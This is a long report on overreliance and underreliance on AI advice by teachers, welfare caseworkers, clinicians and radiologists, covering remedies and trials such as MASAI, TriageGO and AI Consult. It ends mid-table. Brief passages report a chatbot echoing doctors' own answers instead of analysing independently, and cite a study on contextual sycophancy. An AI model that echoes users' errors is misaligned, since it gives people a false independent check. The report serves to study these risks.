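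The teachers had one of the easiest checks in any of these experiments. The list had already marked the pupil's answers, so they only had to count the correct parts and award two points for each. Many of them still didn't fully correct the 5, even though they had all the information they needed to reject it. The time needed to check can't explain why they didn't give the fair grade, though it might for a teacher with 120 essays to return by Friday.

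Grading at school is harder to verify because there is seldom a list. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on an AI's grade or form a stronger judgement of their own. Teachers also have information about pupils that a grading system lacks. In comments at the end of the survey, some mentioned illness, learning difficulties and lessons missed because a teacher was absent. The experiment counted every departure from the list as an error, but at work a teacher may have a good reason for one.

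The caseworkers had little except memory to check the suggestions against, because the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools and the suggestions came without citations. They took about as long over each question with a suggestion as without one (a median of 37 seconds against 38), so the suggestions freed up no time for checking.

Some errors were especially hard to notice because the right answer depended on the client. A SNAP applicant who is over 60 and receives disability or retirement benefits can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger applicant without a disability can't. On the four questions of this kind, caseworkers were right 33% of the time unaided, 68% with a correct suggestion and only 7% with a wrong one. The client's age and disability status were on the screen throughout, but caseworkers had to know that those details affected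 the answer to catch the error.

According to Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot*, the real chatbot shows direct quotations from its sources, which makes it easier for a caseworker to check the answer against the rule while the client is on the phone. Child-protection staff who see a risk score have no rule to check it against. Citations might expose wrong answers and give caseworkers a reason to accept right ones. But a quotation can be accurate and still come from an outdated rule or one that doesn't apply to the client.

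Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible. This would be risky for hard questions, because caseworkers in their study got only 22% of them right without a chatbot, and the policy documents that contain the answers can run to thousands of pages. A ban would protect clients only if caseworkers had time to look up the answers themselves.

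## Trials of training, warnings, confidence displays and explanations

The Los Angeles caseworkers accepted wrong suggestions and rejected right ones, so a useful remedy has to help people tell the two apart, not just make them more suspicious. Researchers have tried training people, warning them, displaying the AI's confidence, explaining its outputs, and having people answer before they see its recommendation. Among the studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that such an intervention helped, five found that it did harm, and six found no explicit effect.

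### Training

AI-literacy lessons rest on the idea that people who know how a system works and where it goes wrong will check its outputs more carefully. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one such lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. A randomly chosen half spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The rest read only a brief introduction. All of them then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong.

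Pupils who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right recommendations, compared with 19.1%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Overall, pupils judged about 57% of the recommendations correctly with the full text and 62% without it.

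The trial had too few pupils to rule out a useful effect. The published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in overreliance to a 13-point rise. The text may also have taught the wrong things. Its readers felt better informed than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly so about its limitations. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text warning people about one specific weakness, that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, did reduce overreliance.

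Even when the pupils rejected a wrong recommendation, they usually failed to solve the puzzle, succeeding only 22 times out of 69. A sceptical reviewer who can't do the work unaided may replace the AI's error with her own.

A longer, more practical lesson had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. There, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out important information.

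Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They accepted nearly as many of the good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), though the difference between the workshop's effects on poor and good prompts was not statistically significant. After using a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test.

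Longer courses don't remove the problem either, since the Pakistani doctors who followed planted errors had all taken a 20-hour course. The most promising kind of training may be practice on outputs known to be wrong, with feedback after each answer. The EDPS recommends similar exercises on known failures, but no randomised trial seems to have tested this training on professionals.

The closest study is *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* by Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026). After a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses in a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change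 was for the better. The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so it can't show whether the training helped.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes three ways feedback can fail: a person's beliefs about the AI may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting what the person does. A hospital that runs feedback exercises should therefore test staff on new cases and not just ask them what they learned. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot.

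### Warnings

Warnings cost much less than courses and can appear on the screen where people work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments with 616 students and online volunteers in total. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue images as having mostly dark or mostly light cells. An AI labelled the first 60 images. It mislabelled all ten that had one particular mixture of cells and labelled the rest correctly. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

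The last stage tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it, as Vicente and Matute had found in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. The table shows how often participants misclassified images with the mixture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of its two subgroups.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
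|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

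Vicente and Matute recommend telling people an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. People told the error rate did better on average than those told the accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital could not depend on the general warning, which nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on, even though the procedures were nearly identical.

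The evidence that warnings reduce lasting bias is also uncertain. In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, people who had used it without a warning made errors 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute take the lack of a significant difference between the 15% and the 6% as a sign that the warning protected people, but the 15% was not significantly different from the 24% either. The differences were in the same direction in all three experiments, so the warning probably has some effect, but it did not stop people from classifying evenly mixed images in line with the AI's bias. A hospital that withdraws a faulty tool should therefore check whether its staff are still making the tool's mistakes.

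People can also know an AI's error rate without knowing which outputs are wrong. In the first experiment, participants who had been told nothing guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, but they made the most errors. A warning about the mixture that the AI always got wrong might have worked much better, but the researchers didn't test one.

The warnings did not make people less accurate on the images that the AI labelled correctly. However, the task was so easy that people could see those labels were right, so there was little room for underreliance. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave people AI advice that got worse during the experiment, and told some of them to stay sceptical and review every piece of it. According to TRR 318, the research centre in Paderborn that ran the study, the instruction did not improve performance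 and tended to worsen it. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display can change from one output to the next, so it could show reviewers which outputs to check more closely. In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues published a randomised trial of such a display with 72 doctors. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. For half the doctors, the panel with the recommendation also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a traffic-light confidence rating for that case.

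Qazi and colleagues calculated the rating by asking three models how confident they were in the recommendation:

mean confidence = (rating 1 + rating 2 + rating 3) ÷ 3

The light was red if the mean fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100%, and green only at 100%. With an invented benchmark accuracy of 90%, the signal would work like this:

| Ratings from the three models | Mean | Colour |
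|---|---|---|
| 95%, 60%, 55% | 70% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 75% | 92% | Orange |
| 98%, 97%, 96% | 97% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

Qazi and colleagues report that doctors with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In their earlier trial, planted errors lowered the same kind of score by 14 points, so the display might recover about half the loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

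The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure, the traffic light or the combination helped. The score is an average over all six cases, so doctors might have gained more than 7.6 points on the cases with errors and lost some of that by rejecting good advice on the others.

Averaging can hide useful disagreement between models. In the second row of the table, one model's confidence is much lower than the other two, but the colour is the same as in the third row, where confidence is high for all three. To tell the rows apart, a doctor would have to notice the difference between 92% and 97%.

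The signal fails more seriously when the models share an error. Suppose each model is confident about one in five wrong recommendations. All three would be confident about only one in 125 if their mistakes were independent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but one in five if they always made the same mistakes. The real figure is probably in between, since the models learn from much of the same material and could all have learned the same outdated guideline. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself, so only two opinions came from other models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

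Agreement between AIs can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with help from several AIs. When a team started with the right answer, AI advice led it to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, this rose to more than 10%.

The trial may have made the signal look better than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the errors, and a model may well detect those more easily than its own. Errors were also unusually common. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are correct. When one in 20 is wrong, only 30% of red lights are correct, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

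*Engaging with AI* (2025) gives some support for confidence displays. It compared several kinds of decision support and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and depart from it when it was wrong. Reflective questions encouraged people to think about the advice, but people still tended to follow it when it was wrong. However, the French pathologists accepted some wrong readings even though the screen had labelled every one of them as low-confidence.

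### Explanations

An explanation should give a reviewer something to check. Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) gave clinicians written cases with AI predictions. Some predictions came with explanations, and some came from a systematically biased model. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who saw a standard model's predictions with explanations were over four percentage points more accurate than at baseline. The biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not undo the harm.

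A newer radiology study had more encouraging results. The researchers manipulated some of the AI's outputs and compared readers' results with and without heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that heatmaps reduced automation bias among the least experienced readers from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced readers started at 30.0% and, with heatmaps, were still misled by about one in six manipulated cases.

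Explanations can also make people accept an output before checking it. RSNA describes a study in which local explanations, which justify one output, led radiologists and other doctors to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

The time it takes to check an explanation may account for some of these differences. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently. When grading software reports that an essay's third paragraph has no source, a teacher can check in seconds, but when it reports that the argument lacks depth, she has to read the essay, as she would have without the software. A heatmap may expose an error when it highlights an irrelevant part of a scan, but it helps much less when it highlights the right part and the software's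 interpretation is wrong.

This would also explain the results of *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The researchers expected that explaining only part of the AI's solution would make people think harder. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, people can check a full explanation quickly.

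The evidence from teaching is less encouraging. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors got the answer wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Tutors also did better than the public when shown highlighted text, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave only its reasoning. People who saw no AI suggestions made fewer errors on the same questions than those who saw them in any form.

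### Answering before seeing the AI's output

Reviewers can also be required to commit to an answer before they see the AI's output. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement so that a person has to think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing has reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions, but people often dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Staff in a hospital or welfare office might look for ways around them.

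*AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

Answering first also doesn't stop people from abandoning a correct answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images, saw the AI's decision and a heatmap, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. The gains still outweigh the losses if the AI is usually right. But people who have committed to an answer can also stick to it when the AI is right. In the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians who answered first rejected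 between 5% and 20% of the AI's correct outputs.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start of each written case or after giving their own answers. The doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%, but they scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. They also took 57 seconds less per case on average, though this difference could be due to chance.

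Everett and colleagues didn't deliberately add errors to the AI's advice, so their trial can't show whether answering first protects doctors from wrong advice. It does show that answering first may be a disadvantage when the advice is mostly good.

In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that it often didn't. A doctor could then mistake a repetition of her own opinion for an independent one. Similarly, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that users' mistakes carried over into the AI's advice and made both the advice and the users' final answers worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A more reliable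 solution would be for the software to analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and to hide its analysis until she has committed to that answer.

### Recommendations that change the threshold

AI recommendations can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, investigated this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence she needs before saying yes. It uses two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is how often she says yes when the thing is present, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is how often she says yes when it is absent. Then

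sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *Z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means that she is better at telling the two apart. A positive *c* means that she needs strong evidence to say yes, and a negative *c* means that she says yes readily.

Suppose two radiologists each read 100 scans with a bleed and 100 without:

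| | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about reporting a bleed | 30 | 10 | 80% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Quick to report a bleed | 10 | 30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The two radiologists are equally accurate and equally able to recognise a bleed, but the first misses three times as many bleeds as the second. If a new AI tool made the second radiologist perform like the first, a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice the change.

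Benk and Miller asked 290 people in Britain to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked without AI. Others received AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. These came alone, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group received the tools and evidence but no recommendation.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. But compared with people working without AI, those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their threshold was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.21 lower when they also had exploration tools and 0.34 lower when they also had an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold that did not differ significantly from that of people without AI, but they averaged 48.5 seconds per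 decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

A lower threshold is not necessarily worse. The participants started out very reluctant to say yes, with a threshold of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards a more even balance. A cancer-screening programme might welcome this change, while a child-protection office might worry about investigating more innocent families. Either would need to count missed cases and false alarms separately to detect the change.

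Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had similar thresholds, although they were better at recognising themes. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so it is uncertain whether the same is true of radiologists or social workers.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Main evidence | Effect | Unknowns |
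|---|---|---|---|
| Short AI-literacy text | Puppart and Aru: 36 pupils, randomised | No clear fall in overreliance; rejection of right recommendations rose from 19% to 37% | Whether a text about specific failures works better |
| Practical workshop | Clerc and colleagues: 116 pupils, not randomised | Fewer poor prompts accepted and better judgement of answers | Whether it lasts beyond two days or works for professionals |
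| Practice on cases with AI | Hayden and colleagues: 185 medical students, no control group | With AI, 65 students improved and 26 got worse | Whether practice on known errors, with feedback, improves later decisions |
| Warnings | Vicente and Matute: 616 people in three experiments | Fewer errors while the AI was on in two experiments, almost no change in the third | Effect on harder tasks and on experienced staff |
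| Instruction to be sceptical | Peters and Scharlau: two image tasks | No improvement, and a tendency to do worse | Whether it helps when people can easily check the advice |
| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light | Qazi and colleagues: 72 doctors, randomised | Diagnostic reasoning 7.6 points higher | Which cue helped, and whether it catches errors that models share |
| Explanations | *AI Watchdog*: five experiments with 731 people; AuntMinnieEurope: radiologists with heatmaps | Less overreliance where checking was easy; heatmaps halved automation bias in junior readers | Which explanations professionals can check quickly at work |
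| Answering first | Everett and colleagues: 70 doctors, randomised | No significant overall difference from seeing the AI first; worse on final diagnosis and next steps | Whether it protects doctors from wrong advice |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Benk and Miller: 290 members of the public | Threshold close to that of people without AI; about 20 seconds slower per decision than with a recommendation | Whether professionals respond in the same way |

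## Triage tools and screening programmes in daily use

Most of these trials used test cases, so a missed error harmed nobody. Researchers studying AI in working hospitals can measure what happens to patients, usually by comparing whole departments or programmes with and without the tool.

### Sorting patients in an emergency department

Within minutes of a patient's arrival at an emergency department, a nurse performs triage, deciding how urgently the patient needs care. American nurses mostly use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). According to ACEP Now's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023), staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 within minutes and often send those at levels 4 and 5 to a separate area for quick treatment. Patients at level 3, usually more than half of the total, face long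 waits.

Under-triage means giving a patient too low a priority. Someone with early sepsis might sit in the waiting room at level 3 while the infection spreads. Over-triage means giving a patient too high a priority, which takes a bed and a team away from someone who needs them more. A nurse can't avoid both by being cautious, because moving one patient up the queue moves others down. ACEP Now describes a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in which nurses mistriaged one patient in three. Only 66% of the patients who needed life-saving treatment had been assigned level 1 or 2.

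*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) describes TriageGO, an AI tool that uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the probability of three outcomes: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level with a plain-language explanation. She records whether she agrees and then assigns a level herself.

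The tool's recommended level is easy to misread because it is based on the chance of admission. Under the standard index, nurses choose between levels 3, 4 and 5 by estimating how many tests and treatments the patient will need. If a patient needs blood tests and a scan but will almost certainly go home, the nurse might choose level 3 and the tool might recommend level 4, though neither is wrong. A nurse who doesn't know about this difference could conclude that the tool, or her own judgment, is unreliable.

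### Before and after the tool arrived

R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues published the main study of this tool in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. They compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States, covering the 180 days before each department adopted the tool and the 180 days after. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* gives the counts for the middle and low levels, and the rest follow by subtraction:

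| Acuity level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High (1–2) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Middle (3) | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Low (4–5) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

The main change was that nurses put far fewer patients in the middle level and far more in the low ones. The number they rated as high acuity hardly changed, although the departments were busier. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports that nurses also became better at identifying patients who later went to intensive care or died in hospital, and that the sickest patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner.

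*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* reports that the median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other changes, it attributes 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Several of its authors work for the company group that sells the tool.

A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the tool's effects from those of other changes. Each department's two 180-day periods fell in opposite seasons, with different illnesses. The departments adopted the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was also changing who came to hospital. Taylor and colleagues did not establish whether patients ended up healthier. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of AI tools for nurse-led triage by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, describes these tools' effect on clinical outcomes as poorly defined.

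### Nurses who agreed and nurses who didn't

Taylor and colleagues also found that nurses who often agreed with the tool generally outperformed the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed always did worse than it. Skilled nurses would agree with an accurate tool more often than weaker colleagues even if none of them saw its output, so this finding doesn't show that nurses should agree more often.

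Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time about whether a patient is high-risk, and a nurse is right with probability *p*, independently of the tool. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = 0.8 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

A nurse who is right 90% of the time agrees with the tool on 74% of patients, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 56%. In a study, the nurse who agreed more would have better results, even though the tool had influenced neither nurse. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision-support tool). The mix of patients could have a similar effect, since a nurse who sees more clear-cut cases will agree with the tool more often and make fewer mistakes.

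Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing each nurse's record before and after the tool arrived, or by randomly choosing which nurses see its recommendations.

The high-agreement nurses performed better than the tool, so they can't have accepted every recommendation, and their overrides must have done more good than harm. A department that set a target for agreement would discourage those overrides. The low-agreement nurses would have scored better on these measures by accepting every recommendation, whatever their reasons for rejecting some.

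Adding nurses' judgement to a model's predictions doesn't always improve them. In a study summarised by epocrates, triage nurses were 81.6% accurate at predicting whether patients would be admitted, compared with 85.4% for a machine-learning model. Combining the two was no better than the model alone. But admission is only one part of urgency, and a nurse's glance at a patient may be more useful for recognising someone about to collapse.

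### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has stronger evidence, because researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

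This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%, according to Sánchez, from two readings per mammogram to about 1.12. That implies that roughly 88% of the women had a single reader and 12% had two. If a single reader missed a cancer, there was no second radiologist to catch it.

Sánchez brings together the results of the trial's two latest analyses:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
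|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some grew after the mammogram, but radiologists missed others that were already visible on it. If the AI had made radiologists much less watchful, the number of interval cancers should have risen. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, designed the final analysis to test whether AI support was no worse than standard reading on this measure, and found that it was no worse.

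ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That is the difference between 1.55 and 1.76, or about 82 women against 93. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so chance could easily explain it. The interval cancers in the AI arm were also less often invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), but these comparisons were only descriptive.

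The benefit of finding additional cancers at screening is also uncertain. AI support found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them exposed women to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The rise in sensitivity doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because sensitivity rises with every additional cancer found at screening, whether or not finding it helped the woman.

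### Why the trial and the laboratory can both be right

In the eye-tracking experiment with British screening readers, AI lowered the readers' sensitivity from 71% to 39% on cancers the software missed. The Swedish programme still found more cancers with AI than without it. These results are compatible if the software misses few cancers and helps readers find the rest.

Imagine 1,000 women with breast cancer, of whom the AI marks 900. Radiologists without AI find 738 of the cancers, as the Swedish sensitivity figure implies. If they would find 71 of the 100 that the AI misses, as in the experiment, they must find 667 of the other 900. Now suppose that with AI they find 85% of the marked cancers:

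| | Found without AI | Found with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI marks (900) | 667 | 765 | +98 |
| Cancers the AI misses (100) | 71 | 39 | −32 |
| All cancers (1,000) | 738 | 804 | +66 |

The total with AI is 80.4%, almost exactly the trial's result. The 900 and the 85% are invented, so the example shows only that Swedish radiologists could have been misled as often as the readers in the experiment while the programme still did better with AI than without it. In this example, 32 women have a cancer that a radiologist would have found without AI, and the programme's overall results don't show this.

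A screening programme could look for such cases by reviewing the original mammogram whenever an interval cancer appears. If the cancer is visible and the AI had marked it, the radiologist wrongly dismissed the mark. If it is visible but unmarked, the radiologist may have made an omission error. The programme needs to count the two separately to decide what to teach its radiologists, because the first mistake calls for more reliance on the software and the second for less.

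### Better notes and similar outcomes in Kenya

The Kenyan trial that Sumant Ranji cited to argue against autonomous AI doctors tested a language model in ordinary primary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes how 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi were randomly assigned to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor present. AI Consult used GPT-4o to check their notes as they typed and automatically gave advice, with a red alert if something seemed wrong or harmful.

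In one case reported by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. Prompted by the tool, she referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent the child home.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had AI (adjusted odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). The odds ratio for treatment plans was similar, at 1.71. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI, and the difference was not significant.

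The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI even though the raw percentages do not. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. If failure is more common at some clinics than others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjustment accounts for this and gives an estimate of five fewer failures with AI per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

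The tool may therefore have helped a little, but the trial was too small to confirm this. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so there are few failures to prevent. The experts also judged diagnoses from the written record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Prescribing of malaria drugs and of antibiotics for fever was similar in both groups, though it should have differed if the tool had greatly improved decisions.

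Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts from daily practice. The experts rated 91.8% of the alerts' advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

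Most of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been underreliance, because only 42 of the 1,000 alerts gave unsafe or inappropriate advice. At least 674 of those decisions therefore involved other alerts. Some of the experts' criticism may be unfair, since a clinician who has met the patient may know things that aren't in the notes. Still, a tool can't reduce treatment failure much if clinicians don't follow its advice.

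How a clinic introduces the tool may affect its results. An earlier study in the same network, Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. They say the results depended on fitting the tool to the clinicians' workflow and actively encouraging them to use it. In the later trial, the researchers added no incentives or enforcement. The two studies also measured different things, so a difference in encouragement is only one possible reason for the later trial's weaker result.

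### Colonoscopy on days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence of deskilling, or loss of unaided skill, among doctors. The study covered four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors performed colonoscopies both with and without it.

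The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous type of polyp. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

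Deskilling is one explanation, but there are others:

- The patients may have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger in the second period, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, they didn't know why over a third of the patients had come.
- The doctors may have been rushed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The study has no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel.
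- The first period may have been unusually good. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if their early results were partly luck.

Results from the days when AI was on also suggest that something else changed. The detection rate on those days was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that doctors achieved before they had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. In a randomised trial, the same system had raised detection by about a fifth. If it helped as much in Poland, either the doctors had become much worse in a few months or there was less to find.

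Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change naturally over so short a time. The same reasoning makes it harder to believe that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma after a few months of part-time help from AI. They may instead have paid less attention on days when the AI was off, which is the explanation the researchers favour. Inattention would put patients at the same risk as lost skill, but a doctor could recover from it much faster. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

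A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
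|---|---|---|---|
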